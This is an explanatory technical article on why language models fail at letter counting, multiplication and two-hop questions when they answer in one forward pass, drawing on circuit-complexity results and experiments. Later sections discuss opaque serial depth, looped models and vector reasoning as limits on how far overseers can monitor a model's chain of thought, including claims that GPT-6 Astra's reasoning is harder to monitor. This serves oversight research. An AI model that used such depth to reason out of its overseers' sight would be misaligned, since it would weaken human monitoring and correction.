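# Failures that language models overcome by writing out steps but not in a single forward pass

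## Forward passes, written steps and the three failures

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained to predict how a text continues. For years these models failed at certain small tasks when they had to answer immediately, but mostly succeeded when they first wrote out intermediate steps. Researchers have studied three cases closely: counting the letters in a word, multiplying two long numbers, and combining two remembered facts. The difference comes from how a model produces text. It runs the same network repeatedly, and each run, called a forward pass, produces one small piece of text.

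### How a model turns text into more text

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a compromise. If every token were a whole word, the model would have to choose from an enormous vocabulary at every step, especially if it handles many languages. Single letters would leave it very few options, but it would need many more predictions to write the same sentence, and each prediction takes computation. Tokenizers therefore give frequent strings of characters their own tokens. The one for OpenAI's GPT-4o cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers instead of the word's letters.

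Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Each token's number selects a learned vector, a list of typically thousands of values, and this vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Writing xᵢ for the vector at position i, and leaving out some rescaling, a standard layer does two things in turn:

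xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

Attention moves information between positions. Position i computes a "query" vector, and each position up to and including i computes a "key" and a "value". The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on its value, and the weighted average of the values goes into the stream at position i. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately and transforms what attention has gathered there.

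Each position in a prompt can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that in experiments that pad a prompt with extra tokens, the padding can therefore help only if it comes after the question. The model can compute something at those positions and retrieve it when it answers, whereas positions before the question have no access to the question.

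After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. That ends the forward pass. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this process, called autoregressive generation, until it picks a token that marks the end.

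Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. If the model works out an intermediate result in a late layer, the early layers have already run and cannot use it. If the model writes the result down, the new token enters at the first layer in the next pass, and every layer can use it. How much a model can compute without writing out steps is partly a mathematical question about the network's depth. Depth is no longer always the number of layers, because a looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it emits a token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, is built this way.

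### Chain of thought and reasoning models

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, traces the idea of letting a model write out its steps to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations, mainly for problems about computer programs. The version that spread came from Google, where Wei, Wang and colleagues changed only the worked examples in the prompt, not the model, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

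Wei and colleagues' first example is a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? They put a solved problem about tennis balls before the question. When that solution gave only the answer, the model replied 27, which is wrong. When the solution included the arithmetic, the model also wrote out its steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. They called this intermediate text a chain of thought, often shortened to CoT.

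When given eight examples with written-out steps, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. On problems that take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did not benefit either, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

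Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. In one variant, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the required equation. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as writing no steps. The second result is expected because attention is one-directional, so nothing written after an answer can affect it. The first result now looks less general. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that several newer models do somewhat better on mathematics when the prompt includes filler tokens, which are added tokens with no relevant content, such as a count from 1 to 300.

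Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its steps, without worked examples (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2025) pooled results from over 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that writing out steps brought large gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains elsewhere.

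In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to write out steps without being prompted to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick, and noted that OpenAI hid the reasoning tokens from users. Models that routinely write a long chain of thought before answering are now called reasoning models.

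### The three failures, in both conditions

Many 2024 models answered 2 when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" and made to reply with only a number. The correct answer is 3. A model that is allowed to write out steps can spell the word and keep a tally: s, t, r (one), a, w, b, e, r (two), r (three), y. Spelling the word makes each letter a separate unit in the text, whereas before the letters were grouped into "st", "raw" and "berry".

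For multiplication, consider 4,387 × 2,956. A model that has to answer immediately must begin with the leading digits of the product, the ones that on paper come last, after all the carrying. A failed attempt can still look respectable: 12,894,572, say, has the right number of digits and is off by less than one percent. Written out, the task becomes four easier products and a sum:

- 4,387 × 2,000 = 8,774,000
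- 4,387 × 900 = 3,948,300
- 4,387 × 50 = 219,350
- 4,387 × 6 = 26,322

The total is 12,967,972. The model can break each line down further if needed, and all four numbers are already in the text when it adds them.

The third example is the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may state each fact correctly when asked separately but still name the wrong element when the first word of its reply has to be the answer. When it writes out steps, it states that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unstated middle item, here 86, the bridge entity. Combining the two facts inside the network, without writing down the bridge entity, is an example of latent reasoning.

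Each of the three failures was observed in certain models at certain dates, under test conditions that take some care to set up, and none is a permanent limit of language models.

### Making a model answer at once

Researchers call a reply without any written steps a no-CoT answer. The simplest way to get one is to ask for it. Greenblatt told models to answer immediately, with "no words, no reasoning, just the number". Before the real problem, Greenblatt included ten solved ones, formatted as earlier exchanges in which the assistant had replied with only the answer. Where the provider allowed it, as Anthropic did, Greenblatt also used prefilling, which meant starting the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token had to be part of the answer. For other models, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is a weaker constraint because the model still starts its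 own reply.

Reasoning models are harder to test without written steps because they have learned to write before they answer. Some have a setting that turns reasoning off. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, had none, so testers started the answer for it and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), testers set the model's reasoning effort to "low" and wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that declared an "immediate-recall mode" and forbade planning and checking. Astra complied almost perfectly, with no reasoning tokens recorded. The token count comes from the provider's own interface, so an outside tester who cannot see the hidden text depends on the provider to count it correctly.

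A no-CoT answer can also take more than one forward pass. The letter count "3" fits in a single token, but 12,967,972 usually takes several, and each later pass can use the digits already written. The Astra test separated the two kinds, with 31 benchmarks that call for a single-token answer and 6 that call for longer output. The format of an answer can also let the model work in steps. Fu and colleagues asked models for the count of every letter in a word, as a structured list without further text. The model writes each letter and its count in turn, so it spreads the task over many passes without explaining anything.

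A model that saw a problem and its solution in training may recall the answer without computing it, and the output looks the same either way. Greenblatt found signs of this in several well-known collections of competition problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 percent of them without written steps, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that computed the answers should fail more often on harder problems, so Greenblatt assembled a new set from easier or more obscure competitions, where success did fall with difficulty. So many people have now discussed "strawberry" online that a recent model's correct answer of 3 is also poor evidence that it counted the letters.

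### Tools for studying a single pass

Test scores show whether a model fails. To find where in the network the failure arises, researchers examine the activations, which are the values the network computes during a forward pass. They usually need access to the model's parameters to do this. Much of the research on the tasks above uses three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from activations. To look for the bridge entity in the Tesla question, a researcher would collect the residual stream at one position and layer for many questions about people's ages at death, and fit a formula such as age = w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are learned. If the formula also predicts the age for people left out of the fitting, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe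 can also compute the quantity from other information in the activations, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes trained on scrambled labels.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model normally applies only after the last layer, which ranks the tokens at that depth. If "86" ranks high in the middle layers and "radon" ranks high near the last layer, the model seems to have found the age first and the element second. The method works only to the extent that the middle layers represent information in the same format as the output. An early layer might encode Tesla's age in some other direction of the vector, in which case the logit lens would return noise, so not seeing the bridge entity is weak evidence that it is absent.

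Activation patching tests for causes. Albert Einstein died at 76, and element 76 is osmium. A researcher runs the question once with Tesla and once with Einstein, then repeats the Tesla run with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Einstein run. If the answer changes from radon to osmium, that activation influences the answer. But it might hold Einstein's identity rather than the number 76, with the age looked up later. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher can patch in an activation from a question that reaches 76 by another route. If the answer doesn't change, the activation may still matter, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. Patching can also put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

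All three tools are well suited to studying unaided answers, because everything of interest happens between the question and the next token. A reasoning model that multiplies two numbers correctly may run hundreds of passes, linked largely by text that anyone with access to the chain can read. Models are also getting better at answering without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this no-CoT capability as measurable and reports that it rises as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Much of what researchers know about the three failures comes from models that had to answer at once, which raises the question of what studies of the unaided pass still teach if models now succeed by writing out steps.

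## What limits a single forward pass

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a transformer can do many computations in parallel before producing each token but only a limited number in sequence. A longer prompt lets the network compute at more positions in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps a transformer can carry out in one pass when each step depends on the one before. The input is a list of rotations, one token each, drawn from the 60 in a mathematical group called A5. The answer is the single rotation equivalent to performing them all in order, so guessing succeeds one time in 60. The researchers trained small transformers to answer without written steps. During training, the networks had to predict the running result at every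 position, so a lack of feedback cannot explain their failures. A two-layer network followed about the first 8 rotations correctly, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved every length tested, up to 128.

Each layer therefore did the work of several steps. One way to do this is to combine the first rotation with the second while combining the third with the fourth, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight rotations take three rounds this way, instead of seven steps from left to right. Depth therefore limits the number of rounds of parallel work, and some tasks that people do one step at a time need very few rounds.

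### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are diagrams of logic gates where bits flow one way, from the inputs to an output. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a bit passes through on the longest route to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists consider families with a circuit for each length n and ask how fast size and depth must grow with n. Three classes of these families matter here, and in all of them size grows at most polynomially in n.

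- AC⁰ circuits have constant depth. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate may read any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ circuits also have constant depth, but may use majority gates as well, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log n, but each gate reads at most two inputs.

Each class contains the one before it. AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot take a majority vote over n bits. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is also strictly smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. The rotation puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, the two classes would be equal.

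Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass on an input of n tokens if every number inside the network has at most about log n bits. A layer consists of multiplications, sums over positions and divisions, and a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do all of these on numbers that short. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. The limit comes from processing all positions in parallel, which also makes transformers fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

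What a forward pass can compute depends on the precision assumed for its numbers. Earlier proofs assumed infinitely precise numbers to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. A number with log n bits can hold a position in the text or a count up to n, but not the whole input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, which is closer to the 16 or 32 bits of real hardware. Under that assumption, a forward pass falls within AC⁰, so it cannot count when the input is long enough.

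In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets, such as (7 × 5) + (6 − 2), with all values taken modulo a prime number. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the value directly for expressions of every length. The same holds for solving systems of linear equations. They point out that the obstacle is how poorly these problems divide into parallel parts, rather than the total amount of arithmetic.

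All of these limits concern inputs that grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is small. Their later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), shows that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading from left to right. It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The result also gives input sizes that a fixed number of layers can handle. With 32 layers, as in some small open models, suitable parameters exist for strings of up to 107 symbols and networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures are about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. The theorem guarantees only that such parameters exist, and training may never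 find them.

### What written steps add

Once a model can read its own output, the single-pass theorem no longer applies, and Merrill and Sabharwal had set that case aside. They returned to it a year later. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
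|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All regular languages, including the rotation puzzle, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Surprisingly, Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

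Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for fixed-precision transformers. A constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, roughly because each token can record the output of one gate. With about log n steps, it can compute only functions in AC⁰.

Feng and colleagues constructed tiny transformers that solve their two problems by writing out steps. Five layers are enough to evaluate bracketed expressions of any length if the model carries out one operation at a time and rewrites the expression after each, and four are enough for the linear equations. Every written step passes through the whole network again, so the effective depth grows with the length of the text. In their experiments, transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and handled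 longer inputs than they had seen in training.

Language models fail at letter counting, multiplication and two-hop questions in a single forward pass, but the theorems do not support the claim that any of these tasks is too sequential for one pass.

### The three tasks are shallow

Suppose a model has learned how many times "r" occurs in each token of its vocabulary. To count the "r"s in "strawberry", it looks up 0 for "st", 1 for "raw" and 2 for "berry", all at the same time, and adds them up. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) lists the addition of many numbers among the problems in TC⁰. A single attention head can compute the average count per token by spreading its weight evenly over the tokens, and the network then multiplies that average by the number of tokens to get the total.

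Multiplication looks more sequential because schoolchildren carry from one column to the next. A circuit does not have to wait for the carries. In 4,387 × 2,956, it can compute all 16 products of single digits at once and then add up the columns, again all at once:

| Column | Sum of digit products |
|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 = 42 |
| Tens | 8×6 + 7×5 = 83 |
| Hundreds | 3×6 + 8×5 + 7×9 = 121 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 3×5 + 8×9 + 7×2 = 125 |

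To find the thousands digit of the answer, it adds these four with their place values, 42 + 830 + 12,100 + 125,000 = 137,972, and reads off the 7. The calculation uses only digits of the two original numbers, so separate parts of the circuit can find every digit of the answer at the same time. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves that this extends to the full written worksheet of long multiplication, including every partial product, running sum and carry.

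*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction that follows k hops along a chain of references in the prompt with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Two hops take three layers, and sixteen take six. The number of layers grows slowly because the network can repeatedly double the number of hops it covers. Once each position stores where one hop leads, it can look up the result stored at that destination to find where two hops lead, and then do the same to find where four lead.

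This construction does not directly cover the Tesla question, because both facts are stored in the model's parameters and not in the prompt. Still, if one lookup takes a fixed number of layers, two lookups do too, although the second must happen in a later layer than the first.

Under Li and colleagues' stricter assumption about precision, however, counting and multiplication fall outside what a single pass can do on long inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that transformers can express multiplication with unlimited precision but not with fixed precision. It's hard to see how a limit on long inputs could explain an error on a ten-letter word. A problem in TC⁰ can also need more layers or more width than a particular model has, because the class only requires that the depth be some constant. This could matter for 20-digit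 numbers, but it seems unlikely to matter for the short examples above, given that eight layers were enough to follow about 110 rotations.

### Three possible causes of a failure

When a model fails without written steps, it may be that no setting of its parameters would produce the right answers in a single forward pass. Suitable parameters may also exist that training did not find. Or the model may compute something it needs, such as the bridge entity, but not use it to produce the answer.

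The rotation puzzle is the clearest example of a computation that a network cannot express. As the theory predicts, the networks in He et al. failed beyond a certain length despite receiving feedback at every position, and adding layers moved the limit.

In another of their experiments, training was at fault. They gave the same kind of network a different group of 60 elements, called A₄ × Z₅, for which constant-depth circuits do exist. On sequences of 128 elements, the networks without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right. A network would get the same score by counting to find the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the elements, then guessing among the four remaining possibilities. In theory, a network could find the rest in one pass, but training did not produce one that did.

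A failure to learn a task can look like a lack of depth. He and colleagues also gave the rotation puzzle in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and included in the prompt a table of what each rotation does. Without written steps, no model got more than 3 percent right at any length, even with four rotations. They present this as the drop to chance that their theory predicts. But the models did just as badly on two groups that constant-depth circuits can handle, one of them A₄ × Z₅, and a two-layer network built for the task could follow twice as many rotations. The Qwen3 models had a harder task because they had to read the table from the prompt, but a lack of depth is still a poor explanation for a failure at four steps. More likely, they had never learned to do this kind of lookup repeatedly within one pass.

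Researchers can test whether training is the obstacle by training the same architecture in a different way. Implicit chain-of-thought training gradually removes the written steps until the model answers without them. This adds no layers, so if the model then answers correctly in one pass, the architecture could already express the computation.

Diagnosing unused information requires tools that look inside the network. Suppose a probe first finds the number 86, Tesla's age at death, in the residual stream at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, but layers 10 to 15 link atomic numbers to elements. The model then computes the age too late to look up the element with that atomic number, radon. If patching the representation of 86 into layer 9 makes the model answer "radon", that supports this explanation. Strictly speaking, this is also a failure of training, since the same network with other parameters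 could have arranged its facts in a usable order. It deserves its own name because fixing it may require much less change than learning the whole task.

The cause of a failure also affects whether we should expect it in future models. If a task needs more depth than a model has, models of similar depth should keep failing at it, but a failure caused by training can disappear in a later model with the same architecture.

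### Measuring depth in a real model

Counting layers is a crude way to compare how much sequential work different models can do, because architectures differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more exact measure. They write the computation as a circuit and mark the points where a person could read an intermediate result, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through none of these points. They are interested in safety, because an overseer can see more of a model's reasoning when the model can do less between readable points.

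Each gate in the circuit may apply one operation, such as addition or multiplication, to two numbers, or one reasonably smooth function to a single number. Because a gate can add only two numbers, adding d numbers takes ⌈log₂ d⌉ rounds of pairwise addition. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of precomputed answers. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally infeasible, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

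Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such a bound by hand for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Its residual stream has 1,152 values per position, so a sum over them takes 11 rounds. Multiplying the stream by a matrix of learned weights costs 12: one round of multiplications and 11 of additions. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back over at most 512 tokens, and the longest path through one of these layers adds up as follows:

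| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| MLP | 28 |
| Four normalisation steps, at 17 each | 68 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

The other four layers attend to the entire text. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, their longer sums raise each layer's depth to 181. Converting the input token into a vector adds 19, and the final normalisation and output scores add 29. The bound for the whole pass is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 29 = 4,490. For the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the bounds are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662.

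Normalisation only rescales a vector, yet it adds almost as much to these depth figures as attention does, so a bound of 4,490 doesn't mean that the model can carry out 4,490 steps of reasoning. Comparisons between architectures also need care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the researchers infer that such models are probably shallower. But part of the gap arises because their example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

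Researchers at Redwood Research published a variant of the measure on the organisation's blog in September 2026, and later as a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, changed the rules for gates and, more importantly, the test for what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left this partly to judgement. They suggested checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate text, or asking how strongly training had pushed that text away from ordinary language. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if three conditions hold:

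- The model learned to produce such tokens by imitating human-made material in pretraining.
- Nobody has since added outputs without such an origin, such as raw vectors or newly invented tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for its activations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the measured depth, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. The measure is designed this way so that a developer can determine the depth before training starts. But a garbled chain of thought still counts as readable, so the measure cannot replace tests of whether overseers understand what a model writes.

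The change in gates greatly affects the depth figures. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several simple operations can merge into one. In the blog version, Redwood Research used this freedom, and also ran the normalisation steps alongside other work, to lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found 4,490 for the same network. A depth figure therefore means little without its counting rules, and Redwood recommends that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's.

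Redwood's approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d values and a text of S tokens is

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Only the number of layers affects depth much, because everything else in the formula is inside a logarithm. Open models have deepened slowly, and Redwood estimates that at historical rates of growth in training compute, depth would double every three to four years. The formula fails for some newer designs. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, a repetitive normalisation procedure that handles only 16 numbers at a time adds about 12,200 to the depth, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition of depth.

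### Long answers, filler tokens and loops

The meaning of "one forward pass" is less clear when the answer has more than one token. He and colleagues proved that any fixed number of passes is still equivalent to some constant-depth circuit, even if each pass can use the output of earlier ones. An answer that always takes three tokens therefore has the same kind of limit as a one-token answer, but with a greater constant depth.

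The theorem does not apply to multiplication, because the product of two n-digit numbers has up to 2n digits and the number of passes therefore grows with the problem. In practice, these extra passes are less useful than free-form steps would be. The model can write only the digits of the answer, starting with the leading ones, so it has nowhere to write partial products. The opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass, since every digit is a readable token.

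Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute at, but their content is fixed in advance, so they cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. He and colleagues describe them as adding width without depth. They cite *Let's think dot by dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) as evidence that filler can reproduce some of the gains from written steps, but argue that this can happen only on tasks that divide into parallel parts. When they replaced the written results in the rotation puzzle with filler, accuracy fell from 100 percent to chance.

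The additional width can still be useful. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that such tokens enlarge the set of problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve. This is compatible with the TC⁰ limit, which already allows for a text of any polynomial length. A network with few positions may run out of room for parallel work before it runs out of layers. Filler also increases depth very slightly, because attention sums over more positions. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gemma 3 1B, 300 filler tokens after a 1,000-token prompt would add about 3 to a depth bound of roughly 4,450. Parallel work therefore explains the gains that Greenblatt measured on mathematics problems better than longer chains of reasoning do.

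Looped transformers add depth by repeating layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the network has s initial layers, a block of r repeated layers, and t final layers. With k repetitions, a token passes through s + rk + t layers, although the model stores parameters for only s + r + t. Geiping and colleagues tried this design in 2025 with a language model called Huginn. A loop with a fixed number of repetitions is a deeper transformer whose layers share parameters, and it stays within TC⁰. If the number of repetitions can grow with the input, the model can solve problems that no fixed-depth transformer can. Merrill and Sabharwal found extra depth more efficient for this, relative to the work involved, than either extra width or written steps.

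Looping may matter especially for two-hop questions. If the model finds the bridge entity late in the first repetition of the block, it can still look up the second fact in the next repetition, even if that fact is stored in an early layer of the block.

A looped model is still very different from one that reasons for long stretches without producing text. Some experimental models feed their last layer's vector back into the first layer in place of a token. Neither definition of opaque serial depth counts such vectors as readable if training shaped them only to be useful to the model. A thousand of these steps would make the opaque depth a thousand times that of a single pass, whereas looping through a whole network twice only doubles it.

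### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, which the press has described as a looped transformer. In response to concerns about the design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Sheffield et al.).

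The statement does not settle whether Astra is looped. Redwood points out that a developer could replace a 120-layer network with two rounds through 60 layers and leave the depth unchanged. If "computation graph" refers to the path between two tokens, the statement does rule out a model that runs through hundreds of opaque rounds before each token. It does not reveal Astra's absolute depth, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's depth either.

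It also doesn't show how Astra compares with the models just before it. Redwood finds it plausible that OpenAI's strongest earlier models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That one increase would equal several years of growth at the rate Redwood estimates for standard transformers. In He and colleagues' small networks, doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations that a single pass could follow. Astra's reasoning is also considerably harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Redwood says the cause is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

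## Letter counting

To count the "r"s in "strawberry" without writing out steps, GPT-4o must retrieve the number in each token ("st" has 0, "raw" has 1 and "berry" has 2) and add these up.

Tokens do not show their spelling, so a model has to learn it from training text. It has to do this more than once for the same word, because a word can be encoded as different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens across these variants. It splits the plain lower-case word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so counting the r's means adding 1 + 0 + 2.

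When the model spells the word out, it can count the letters it has written instead of computing this sum, but the spelling still depends on what it has learned about the letters in its tokens.

### Tokenization, repeated letters and training

Tokenization is the most popular explanation for the failure. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested it by changing how the text splits into tokens. They generated random strings of "a"s and "b"s, 1,000 for each of three length ranges, and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters. In some versions they put separators between the letters. Quotation marks and commas together gave every letter a token to itself. In half of the tests the model had to answer at once, and in the other half it had to write down a running count. For the letter "a", it got these percentages right:

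| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Giving each letter its own token helped most when the model also wrote out its steps. Without steps, separate tokens helped on short strings but hardly at all on long ones, so the model had trouble adding up the letters even when each had its own token. Writing out steps did not help on long strings that were not split into letters. The model's errors on those strings were all undercounts, as one would expect if it missed letters inside tokens such as "abaa".

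Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail to count without writing out steps because transformers have a fixed depth and counting has to proceed one item at a time. But a network can add in parallel, and they acknowledge that parameters suitable for counting exist, though ordinary training does not seem to find them.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion about tokenization. They fed 500 English words to open models letter by letter instead of in the usual tokens, and accuracy stayed about the same or fell. In both studies, visible letters were not enough, but the results conflict on short strings, where GPT-4o mini in the other study gained about 20 points from separate letters even without written steps. The studies used different models and different material, English words in one and random strings in the other. Models normally receive English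 words in their usual tokens, so a word split into letters may be harder to recognise, whereas random strings have no familiar form.

Fu and colleagues looked for properties of words that predict errors by having eight models count every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but still made a mistake in 17 percent of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. How common a word was made almost no difference. The best predictor was the number of repeated letters (the word's length minus its number of distinct letters), whose correlation with errors ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across the models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. The models rarely reported letters that were absent from the word. They mainly miscounted letters that occurred more than once, usually answering too low.

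Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in one token, like the "r" in "berry", with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. Errors should be more common in the first case if models lack information about the letters inside a token, and in the second if they cannot add counts across tokens. Error rates were similar in both cases. One possible explanation is that most letters occur in a word once or not at all, so models learn to favour those answers.

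Repetition cannot fully explain the errors, though. Fu and colleagues found more errors with common letters such as "e" and attributed this to those letters occurring more often within a word. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by drawing "z", "b", "r" and "e" equally often in strings of 80 to 100 letters. GPT-4o mini still counted "z" correctly 62 percent of the time and "e" only 52 percent, even when the letters were in separate tokens and it wrote out its steps.

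*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) repeated this kind of analysis on a much larger scale, with seven models and strings of 4 to 10 letters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 89 percent of cases, and the average across models was 77 percent. Accuracy correlated at −0.31 with the true count, −0.21 with word length and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Tokens mattered more when the model had to locate a letter, such as the first "e" in "cheese". In that task, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. These correlations compare one tokenized word with another, so they cannot show how well the same models would count if they had been trained on single letters.

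A third explanation is that the models had too little practice. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset. They used 7,790 words, each paired with its number of "r"s, and tested the model on 7,790 others:

| Model | Errors on "r" (%) | Errors on "a" (%) | Errors on "m" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
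| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on "r" | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
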